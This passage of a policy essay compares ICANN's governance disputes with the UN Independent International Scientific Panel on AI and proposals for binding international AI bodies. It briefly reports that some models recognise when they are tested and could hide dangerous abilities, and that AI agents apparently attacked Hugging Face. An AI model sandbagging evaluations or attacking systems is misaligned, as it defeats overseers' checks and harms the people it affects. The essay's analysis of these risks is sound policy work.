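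Governments had objected in the meantime. The US government wrote to ICANN recommending against the domain, and other governments also sent letters. During WSIS, which was taking place at the time, some governments were questioning whether ICANN should exist at all. The Register (2010) describes ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, trying to placate governments while arguing that ICANN had to stay independent of them. The GAC raised concerns in its 2006 Wellington communiqué, including about the protection of children, as an opponent of the domain later reminded ICANN in a letter (Duke, 2011).

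On 30 March 2007 the board refused the application by nine votes to five, with Twomey abstaining. It cited comments from the GAC and the public, and also found that ICM had failed the test for a sponsored community. Pressure from governments was therefore officially one reason among several.

ICM took the refusal to an independent review panel, a procedure that ICANN had created about six years earlier and nobody had used. In February 2010 the panel found for ICM by two to one, but its ruling did not bind the board. CircleID's *XXX Saga Continues* (2010) reports that the panel saw grounds for questioning whether the board had been neutral and objective. The panel also noted ICANN's apparent "volte face" after the letter from the US government.

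The board took another thirteen months to act on it. ICANN (2010) lists the steps, which included checks on the company, a draft contract that took account of GAC advice, a review of the draft against that advice, and consultations with the GAC. In February 2011 ICANN's general counsel sent the GAC a paper with the board's position on every item of the GAC's advice (Jeffrey, 2011). The board had set 17 March as the last day for consultation. It approved the contract the next day and published its reasons in *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD* (ICANN, 2011).

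A board of non-governmental directors can therefore go ahead despite governments' concerns. But this board did so only after losing a case, and governments had helped to delay the domain for years even though they had only the right to advise. A company with less money or patience than ICM might have given up in 2007.

### The .amazon dispute

The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its equivalents in Chinese and Japanese. Brazil and Peru led the opposition, arguing that the name belonged with the Amazon region. The GAC gave consensus advice against the applications, and a board committee refused them in May 2014.

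Amazon sought independent review. In its brief for the hearing, Amazon (2017) argued that the GAC had adopted no reason for its advice, and cited testimony from the committee's former chair. Amazon described the advice as a "political veto" that Brazil and Peru had persuaded other governments to accept.

A majority of the panel found for Amazon in July 2017. According to the excerpt in Domain Mondo's *New gTLD .AMAZON IRP Final Declaration, What Happens Next?* (2017), the board's committee had given "complete deference" to the GAC on whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse the application. The committee explained only that it relied on the GAC's advice and on a presumption in favour of such advice. The panel also criticised the GAC for giving the company no chance to submit information, as quoted in Digital Watch's *ICANN advised to re-evaluate the application for .amazon*.

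The panel told the board to look at the applications again, make an independent judgement, and explain why if it still refused them. ICANN also had to pay the costs of the case, about $320,000 based on figures in DomainingAfrica.

The panel did not order ICANN to approve the domain, and the board spent almost two more years seeking information and arranging talks between Amazon and the governments. According to BTW Media, on 15 May 2019 the board found no public policy reason to stop the applications and accepted safeguards that Amazon had offered. Amazon later signed a contract that includes public interest commitments. The objecting governments therefore gained something through negotiation, after the panel had faulted the original refusal.

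The 60% rule cannot explain the board's deference in the .amazon case, because the rule came two years later. The board more likely deferred because refusing meant a public argument with governments, while agreeing seemed to require no explanation. The panel responded by requiring the board to give reasons whether it refuses or agrees. The bylaws now partly require this. When a board decision matches consensus advice, the board must determine whether the advice was a material factor and, if it was, say so in the resolution.

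### How often the board says no

ICANN tracks GAC advice item by item but does not appear to publish a total of advice accepted and rejected. A total would probably be hard to interpret. In one entry in a 2021 edition of ICANN's status list, the GAC asks the board to start discussions on a tracking tool and to help carry out a set of earlier recommendations "to the extent possible". The board can satisfy a request like that in part, or slowly, without voting for or against it.

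A recent disagreement over auctions for new domain names raises the same difficulty. Between 2023 and 2025 the board formally rejected the GAC's advice as first presented, but the two sides then negotiated a different measure, according to BTW Media's account of the supposed governmental veto. In a simple count, this would be a defeat for governments, although they changed the outcome. The dispute is also a better test of the present rules than .xxx or .amazon because the 60% threshold was in force by then, and in this one case the rules worked roughly as intended.

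### Good procedure as NETmundial+10 defines it

The most developed recent statement of how such processes should work is a non-binding text that participants agreed on at NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024 (NETmundial+10, 2024). The meeting had 400 registered participants from 60 countries, according to EFF, a digital rights group. They came from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the engineering community.

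The *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, the main product of NETmundial+10, set out a sequence of steps for running a process that is open to all groups. Under the guidelines, organisers should also set up ways to carry out decisions and hold participants to their commitments, then monitor progress, evaluate the results and change the process if it is not working. Open forums tend to neglect this follow-up work because participants leave once the discussion ends.

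The guidelines are also meant for processes in which only governments vote. CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) welcomes them for this reason, and calls the choice between multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance false. A UN negotiation could adopt much of their procedure and still let states make the final decision. Supporters of state authority would find that easier to accept than ICANN's model.

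EFF approved of the attempt to help less powerful groups take part, but warned that an inclusive process does not make the outcome right. It also argued that some issues do not need a global rule. The GAC's handling of .amazon shows how easily a committee can fall short on basic procedure. Dozens of governments could take part in the decision, but Amazon had no chance to put its case to them.

### Whether the industry runs ICANN

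Critics see ICANN as letting companies write their own rules. Registries and registrars help make policy, and their fees fund the organisation. Commercial groups choose six of the nominating committee's eighteen voting delegates: one each for registries, registrars, internet providers and trademark interests, and two for business users. The users' committee and the non-commercial group together choose another six. Directors cannot vote on decisions in which they have a direct financial interest.

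ICANN's election rules do not give companies control of the board. Companies have a bigger advantage in the policy work that comes before a board vote, because they can pay staff to follow it for years. Members of ICANN's advisory committees are unpaid, though the board may cover their expenses. A volunteer from a consumer group who is away for a few months may miss the main decisions.

Funding public interest groups and tightening conflict-of-interest rules in the policy groups would address industry influence more directly than giving governments more power. The non-commercial groups had more reason than most to worry about industry, yet they opposed a stronger GAC in 2014.

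### ICANN's home in California

ICANN is based in California, so it is subject to American courts and American law, including sanctions law. Other governments can reasonably object that the United States still has influence over ICANN that they do not have, even though it no longer controls the root zone file.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the community's powers depend on the same law. The bylaws base the Empowered Community's right to appoint directors on a section of California's corporations code, and the community can sue if the board ignores that right. An organisation created by treaty might be immune from national courts, which would protect it from the United States but could also protect its leaders from the community. Switzerland or another country might offer comparable rights, but the community would have to rebuild them under a different legal system.

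The reply is convincing for domain names, where the US government has less to gain from interfering. It would be less convincing for an AI body in California, because several of the companies the body oversaw would be American and the US government has strong views about who should regulate them.

### The cost of taking part

ICANN's process is open to anyone, but taking part requires a lot of time and a good command of English. Directors must be able to work in written and spoken English. A government that wants to influence GAC advice has to send an official to the meetings, and a single communiqué can take six drafting sessions. The bylaws set regional quotas for the board, but Jones found that people from richer countries dominated the rest of the process, and little in the bylaws prevents this.

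ICANN has tried to make participation easier. Each world region has its own organisation for individual users, and the public can comment in writing without attending a meeting. The organisers of NETmundial+10 published their statement in the six official UN languages and Portuguese, according to IGF (2025). Translation helps people read the results, but it does less for someone whose employer will not pay for the weeks of work beforehand.

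A small state that cannot follow every UN negotiation can still vote in the General Assembly, but a small charity that misses the policy work at ICANN has no comparable way to influence the outcome later.

### Whether advanced AI has the same conditions

ICANN can make rules without a treaty because domain names have some unusual features. Nearly everyone uses the same root zone. A registry needs a place in it to do business, and gets one by signing a contract with ICANN. The operators also benefit from coordination, because a name that led to different places on different networks would be worth little to its owner.

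Advanced AI has no equivalent of the root zone. A developer can train a model on its own computers and offer it to customers without an entry in any shared list. An AI company that left an international body would still have a working model to sell, whereas a registry that left ICANN's root would lose almost all its users. Advanced chips and large data centres come closest to a shared resource, and a few suppliers control much of the market. But these companies have their own commercial interests, and their governments already use chip exports as an instrument of policy.

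The missing contract might be easier to create. Governments could refuse to buy from developers that had not signed an agreement with the body, or cloud companies could require customers running very large training jobs to sign one. A law could also make the agreement compulsory, but the government that passed it could repeal it, and the arrangement would be closer to ordinary regulation with industry involvement than to ICANN.

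Developers gain from coordinating on some subjects. They all benefit if they learn quickly about new ways of attacking models, and if AI agents from different companies can work together. Shared tests would save them from repeating the same evaluation for every regulator. A board in which companies, engineers and users made decisions together could work well on these subjects, since nobody would have much reason to break what the board agreed.

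Companies have less incentive to comply when a rule would make them delay a profitable model or stop a training run. Each developer may want the others to comply while it carries on, and its expertise helps it argue for an exception. The argument that operators will obey rules they helped to write is weakest in these cases. The rules would also need inspections or penalties, which ICANN can impose only on companies that have signed its contracts.

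Disputes can also take years to settle. The .xxx case lasted about seven years, and Amazon waited five years between the refusal of its application and the board's decision to proceed. These delays annoyed the applicants but did little harm to anyone else. In five years, however, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would double more than eight times, even at the slower end of the UN Panel's estimate. A body that oversaw advanced AI would therefore need a way to impose temporary measures while a dispute continued.

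The closest fit would be a registry that gave AI agents identities other systems could check. If banks and websites refused unregistered agents, developers would need entries in the registry, and the registry could attach contractual conditions to them. Most developers would want it to work, because their own agents would be more useful if others trusted them. The registry could require the operator of a harmful agent to respond to complaints, or it could remove the agent from the list. It would not have comparable leverage over a model that a company trained and used only internally.

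## The case for expert evidence without recommendations

Whoever makes the rules for advanced AI, whether a group of ministers or a mixed board like ICANN's, has to know what the systems can do and what harm they cause. Some people think the most useful international body would be one whose experts describe the capabilities, benefits and risks of AI and leave the choice of policy to others.

Supporters expect experts to keep more credibility if they don't make recommendations. A minister who dislikes a recommendation has a reason to attack the people who made it, and may attack their evidence as well. Supporters also expect rival governments to agree on a description of the facts more readily than on a plan. The United States and China disagree about who should govern AI, but officials in both countries could use the same estimate of how fast AI agents are improving.

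The UN Panel is the main attempt to apply this idea to AI. The UN General Assembly asked it for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, describes its reports in almost the same words.

### How the UN chose and funds the Panel

Members serve for three years, so the first group, appointed in February 2026, will serve until early 2029. The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, applicants came from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on his list.

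The list has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most that the rules allow. The same limit applies to employees of any one company, but there is no limit on members from the technology industry as a whole. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Oweke previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

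Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to report on the Panel's work and hear governments' views.

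The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies partly on voluntary contributions. Its first report (2026) lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund, the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their contributions.

### How members wrote the first report

The Panel published this preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. At the launch, Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

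They worked from existing research, and the reference list has 386 entries. Nine staff members from UN bodies such as ITU and UNESCO acted as rapporteurs, and three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. The editors answered to the Panel for the content.

The Panel's written standard for including a finding was "broad consensus", and the Panel did not expect any member to endorse every point. A finding could therefore stay in even if a few members disagreed with it. Ressa described a stricter standard that would have excluded such a finding. She told journalists that the report contained "the minimum we all agree on", and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report includes no voting threshold or rule for handling dissent.

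When 40 people from different countries and fields agree on a finding, it is unlikely to be just one group's opinion. But when something is left out, readers cannot tell whether the research was too weak or a few members objected. This matters for advanced AI because evidence on the newest systems is usually limited, and a warning may have only minority support while governments can still act on it.

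The Panel tells readers where studies conflict. For example, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel also gives seven examples of subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps non-state groups misuse biology and chemistry, and whether existing AI rules and commitments work.

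### What the Panel found about governance

The Panel's central finding on governance is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before making major decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late for those decisions to help.

Developers contribute to the dilemma because they control most of the information about their own systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, but with AI the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but each company defines those levels itself and no outside body verifies them.

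The tests also have technical weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may score so highly that the test cannot distinguish it from a better model. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and could hide a dangerous ability.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments. Many of them operate inside companies, and people rarely measure whether they work. Nobody has turned human supervision of AI agents into a requirement that an inspector could measure, either. Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. The Panel thinks people are most useful on tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement.

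Most countries could not check the most capable models even if developers gave them access. The Panel cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

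In cybersecurity, for example, the Panel reports that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found flaws in widely used software that human reviewers had missed for decades. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. Developers limited access to these models voluntarily.

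### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the launch by telling governments "do not wait", and warned that they would lose influence over AI if it advanced without shared rules. He then left the co-chairs to present the evidence, out of respect for the Panel's independence. Journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs for policy advice, which they declined to give, according to the United Nations transcript.

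Just after the US government restored access to two Anthropic models that it had earlier withdrawn, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence.

He later argued, more philosophically, that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing and that people distort the facts when they mix the two. He said that people who had seen the political bargaining over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa's reason was more practical: people could use the report in Washington, Beijing and Manila if it contained no policy advice.

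Both of the Panel's co-chairs expected the Global Dialogue to take the next step. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". But the UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and sharing experience, and each session ends with a summary by its own co-chairs. Only the co-chairs of the 2027 session have to seek "common understandings" among governments, as input to the review of the Global Digital Compact. So in its first year, the Dialogue did not have to make the policy recommendations that the Panel could not make.

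An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had explained the science of climate change for decades and it had not worked, so many of its experts had turned to advocacy themselves. Bengio replied that scientists could take part in policy debates outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

This keeps recommendations out of the report, but the same people still make them in public. A government that dislikes Bengio's views on AI policy can cite them as a reason to distrust the Panel. In one answer, Ressa explained that the Panel does not prescribe policy, then said she was no longer speaking as its chair and urged journalists to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act.

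### Where evidence turns into advice

The Panel sometimes went beyond description. In its chapter on human rights and democracy, it said the "most urgent governance shift required" was from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems. Elsewhere it wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that the rise of AI agents "demands action".

A statement about policy can still be evidence. For example, "Independent tests find problems that company tests miss" is a claim about cause and effect that a study could show to be wrong. But calling one reform the most urgent requires weighing damage to democracy against cyberattacks or lost jobs, and people who agree on the facts can reasonably weigh them differently.

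Experts can reduce the problem by working from a goal that governments have already chosen. In a 2018 report, the IPCC found that limiting global warming to about 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Governments had written that temperature into the Paris Agreement three years earlier, so the finding had obvious consequences for policy without the IPCC having to recommend the goal.

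Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI. Until they do, the Panel could describe the likely effects of several options, such as licensing developers or requiring outside tests, without ranking them. Its terms appear to allow this, and it would be more useful to ministers than a list of problems.

### Who controls the wording

An expert body that makes no recommendations can still lose control of its text. At the IPCC, experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments help to choose the questions, review draft reports and approve the summary for policymakers, as Oweke explains. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call the governments' line-by-line approval of the summary the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

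The best-known change to a sentence came at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. The scientists' draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording, and after a long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". This was weaker, since even a quite small influence can be discernible, but governments that had approved the sentence could not easily disown it afterwards.

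Requiring governments to approve a report therefore makes it somewhat less precise but secures some commitment from them. It also takes time. IPCC reports come in cycles of six to seven years, and Oweke finds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a smaller role. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the IPCC as the report's inspiration. Bengio chaired the report, and 96 experts worked on the first edition, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* from Mila, the research institute he founded. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers. They could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers kept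 full discretion over the content.

The UN Panel gives governments no formal role in the drafting. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comments on drafts? | Governments and outside experts | Advisers from countries and international organisations, and outside reviewers | Anyone the Panel chooses to consult |
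| Who has the last word on the summary? | Governments, line by line | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| What can a government do about a sentence it dislikes? | Press for a change before approving it | Object through its adviser | Criticise it after publication |
| How long does it take? | Six to seven years | About a year | About four months for the first report, then yearly |

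Governments can still influence the Panel indirectly, because they can let its mandate lapse at the 2027 review or appoint different people when the current terms end. A member who wants to serve again may keep this in mind, although the resolution does not mention second terms.

Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The Panel's report cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its conclusion that safety depends on developers' goodwill. Governments should therefore be careful about treating agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

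### Whether the Panel is independent

Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the launch. They complained that the report gave readers no way to check whether governments or companies had captured the Panel, though they did not claim that this had happened. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed creating the Panel.

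The UN has a good answer to the question of whether governments can filter the Panel's reports. The Panel wrote that it had "full discretion" over what to include, and as UN experts on mission, its members have each promised not to take instructions from any government. It is less clear who controls the Panel's agenda. The Panel can choose subjects for its shorter briefs, but in its report it also offered to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", without saying whether it could refuse one.

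The UN's reply on money and private interests is weaker. The Panel named its donors, but it did not say how much each gave, whether the support was in cash or in kind, or what conditions came with it. It also did not publish members' declarations of interest. The UN points out that members must disclose their interests to it, but this lets only officials check for conflicts, and the public still has to trust those officials.

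Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' interests. The World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and in advance of reports. The IPCC keeps its disclosure forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics want the UN Panel to publish each member's interests and to have a committee that can make members step aside from subjects where they have a conflict. Four members work for large technology companies, and publishing members' interests would be an easy way to address suspicion.

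They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no one can connect a government's money with a particular brief. And they want the Panel's scientific work kept clearly separate from its secretariat. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the office that job and wanted to draw on a group of UN bodies with AI expertise. ITU and UNESCO do provide some of the staff, and the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

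Nothing suggests that it did, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out. For example, the Panel described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuing talks among developers, governments and scientists. Members may have reached that view on their own. Published records of their discussions, which Tucker and colleagues also request, would help show whether they did.

The critics add that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns about developers assessing themselves and then relies on evidence from developers. This criticism is fair for the cybersecurity example, where the Panel cites Anthropic's own account of its programme and takes the Firefox figures from Mozilla, which was using Anthropic's model. Outsiders may have had no better data, since few people could use the model. But the Panel could still label figures that come from developers and say whether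 anyone else has checked them.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms people already experience. The Panel wrote at length about deepfake pornography, sexual images of children, chatbots and suicide, and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. But it did not explain how it ranked these subjects, and the critics are right to ask for an explanation.

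### Who chooses the questions

An independent panel still has to decide what to study. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that this decision is already political, because it depends on what people think AI is for. In his view, the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as necessary and inevitable, and asks how more countries can take part in it but not whether they should adopt it.

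McNeil's main example is the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The Panel warns about this, but it also discusses how poorer countries could attract private investment in data centres. He points out that a country could build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. More investment could then increase the power of the companies the Panel is worried about.

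The Panel had recognized part of this problem, writing that countries using foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over it. McNeil also attributes a proposed Global AI Fund to the Panel, but the Panel credited the idea to the Secretary-General and wrote only that it "may help". He faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and talent, although its terms do not allow it to recommend any.

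Those terms support his broader argument, though. Governments decided that the Panel would not recommend policies, and excluded military AI before any expert had joined. The Panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and considers the military aspects of chemical and biological risks outside its mandate. Governments might never have agreed on a panel that covered weapons, but readers will underestimate the risks from advanced AI if they take the report as a full account of them.

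The Panel has to choose which topics to cover, but it could explain its choices by publishing the topics it considered, its reasons for dropping some, and suggestions from governments and outside groups. It will face more of these choices, since it plans briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

### Whether independence costs political weight

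Oweke argues that governments respect a body that understands their priorities and political circumstances, and that policymakers may ignore even sound findings from experts who work in complete isolation. He also accepts that heavy government involvement would damage the Panel's scientific credibility.

Governments disagreed about this balance when they negotiated the resolution. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which states could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so his account may favour their concerns, but the resolution, which gave states little control over the Panel, is consistent with it.

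The compromise kept governments out of the Panel's work, but in doing so it also left the Panel without detailed rules that would have helped it prove its independence. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN General Assembly did not create a plenary for the Panel or specify how the Panel should set its working methods. Many of the gaps that Tucker and colleagues found result from these omissions.

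Another drawback of the design is that working quickly leaves less time for review to catch mistakes. The speed is probably necessary, because a report that took six years would be useless for AI, given how fast the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds AI agents are improving. But the Panel's executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text says roughly 60%, only for the United States, and compared with 1940. The error does not affect the Panel's main conclusions, but many ministers will read only the summary.

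The Panel could add more review without requiring governments to approve its reports. It could publish a draft, invite comments from states and outside experts, and answer them in writing, while still deciding the final wording itself. The IPCC already publishes reviewers' comments on its full reports with the authors' replies. A government whose objection had received a serious answer might find the final report harder to dismiss. The Panel's next annual report, its first comprehensive one according to a United Nations (2026) press release, will go to the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The ten months between the two reports are enough for one round of public comments if members agree on the rules early.

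## The case for an AI body with binding powers

The UN Panel can warn that a kind of AI system is dangerous, but it can't stop a developer from releasing one. People who want an international body with binding powers argue that advanced AI can harm countries that had no say in its development, and that competition makes developers and governments less careful.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a model now. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause an accident costing the world $500 billion, but the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. The company's expected loss is $200 million, so it expects to gain from the release, while the world's expected loss is $5 billion. Its government may not want to stop the release either. If a tenth of the damage occurred in its own country, that country's expected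 loss would be $500 million, which is less than the company's expected earnings. And if the company waits, a rival may release a similar model and earn the money instead.

According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs could slow down at any time, and he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack that its AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. No law prevents a company from waiting, but a company that waits alone bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others.

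This is a good argument for rules that apply in several countries, but it doesn't show that one new organisation has to write or enforce them.

### Four institutions proposed in 2023

Many current ideas for such an organisation go back to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The eleven researchers who wrote it included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel. They described four possible institutions and left open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones.

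| Institution | Main work | Power over others | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | None | The IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly check compliance | Audits and certificates, if states agree to them | The atomic energy and civil aviation agencies |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI for countries that lack it | Could give access only to countries that accept its rules | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |
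| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | None | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

The UN Panel now does much of what Ho and colleagues had in mind for the Commission. The Safety Project would depend on developers to share their models. The Collaborative could persuade countries to accept rules by offering them technology, but it might also spread dangerous capabilities to more people.

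Only the Governance Organization would make rules and check whether countries follow them. In the mildest version, governments would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger body would examine each country's regulations and sometimes how well the country enforced them. The strongest would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as the checks became more intrusive.

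### How a country could lose its certificate

Robert Trager, another of the eleven, developed the middle option further with colleagues in a separate paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies.

Take an invented country, Arvania, which has two AI companies and a new regulator. The process might go like this:

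1. Member states agree on a minimum standard. It requires governments to license very large training runs and to see safety tests before a model's release.
2. Arvania's parliament writes the standard into law and gives the regulator power to enforce it.
3. The organisation audits the regulator. Its auditors read the law, check that the regulator has enough qualified staff, and go through a sample of its decisions.
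4. The auditors find that the regulator approved a model without seeing any test results. The organisation gives Arvania a year to fix the problem.
5. Arvania does nothing and loses its certificate. Other members then ban imports of Arvanian AI and of products made with it, and may stop selling Arvania advanced chips.

The details of the standard and the audit are illustrative, but the certificate and the trade penalties come from the 2023 proposal.

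The organisation's main decision would be whether to certify a country. It would never have to fine a company or enter a data centre, and governments would impose the penalties through their own trade laws. Companies would have to show their secrets only to their national regulator, which might make the scheme easier for governments to accept.

Trade restrictions would work best against a country like Arvania, which needs foreign customers and foreign chips. If the United States failed an audit, other countries would have to give up most of the leading models to punish it. Import bans would also do little about a model that a company used only internally, although a ban on chip sales might help.

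International trade law could be another obstacle. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how governments negotiating environmental treaties avoided trade measures because they feared conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules have exceptions for safety and national security, but a country that lost its certificate would probably dispute whether they applied.

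### What the atomic energy agency can compel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an international body with inspection powers. Its strongest powers apply to countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. These countries must declare their nuclear material, keep accounts of it and let inspectors check the accounts. If a government breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board of member governments can report it to the UN Security Council.

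The International Atomic Energy Agency can't force its way into a site or stop a country from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Any serious penalty has to come from the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they don't have to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all their nuclear material. Instead, they have volunteered certain civilian sites. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, countries without leading developers would face the strictest inspections, while the United States and China could choose what to show. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore need broader rights to inspect the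 most powerful states than the IAEA has ever had.

### What the civil aviation agency can compel

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object, but a government that doesn't meet it can notify ICAO of the difference and keep its own rule.

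ICAO audits national aviation regulators and publishes serious safety concerns, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Other governments penalize airlines by refusing to let them in. The European Union, for example, keeps a public list of airlines it bans from its airspace.

Ho and colleagues compare import limits on AI to the way states bar flights from countries without ICAO certification. The comparison is slightly off, because ICAO audits countries rather than certifying them, and each government decides which airlines to admit. Trager's organisation would have the formal power to certify countries, which ICAO lacks, but it would still rely on national governments as ICAO does.

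Aviation rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules would be. Aircraft have to land at airports, where officials can inspect them or turn them away, but an AI developer can sell access to a model over the internet or publish it for anyone to download. Governments could block payments and penalise large companies that used a banned model, but keeping the model out altogether would be much harder.

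### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Some newer proposals would apply earlier, while a developer is still training the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

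This treaty would let an international network stop an Arvanian company, which only Arvania's own regulator could do under Trager's scheme. It would also cover models that the company never planned to sell. However, governments would have to let the network interrupt the work of their most valuable companies, which is much more to ask than accepting an audit of their regulators.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that would cap the size of training runs, ban some kinds of AI research and track advanced chips. Developers could not exceed the cap even if they passed an audit. The institute accepts that the political will for this does not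 yet exist.

A third group wants the UN at the centre. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from a programme led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It argues that AI's risks affect every country and that no country can contain them with its own rules. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for making cooperation harder. Trager's scheme would use limits on chip sales as a penalty, so the two approaches conflict on one of the few means of pressure available.

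By late 2026, governments had not taken up any of these plans. China's main institutional project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has no publicly known power to inspect or stop a developer. In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A US law could bind American developers without a treaty but would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

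### Slow, captured or out of date

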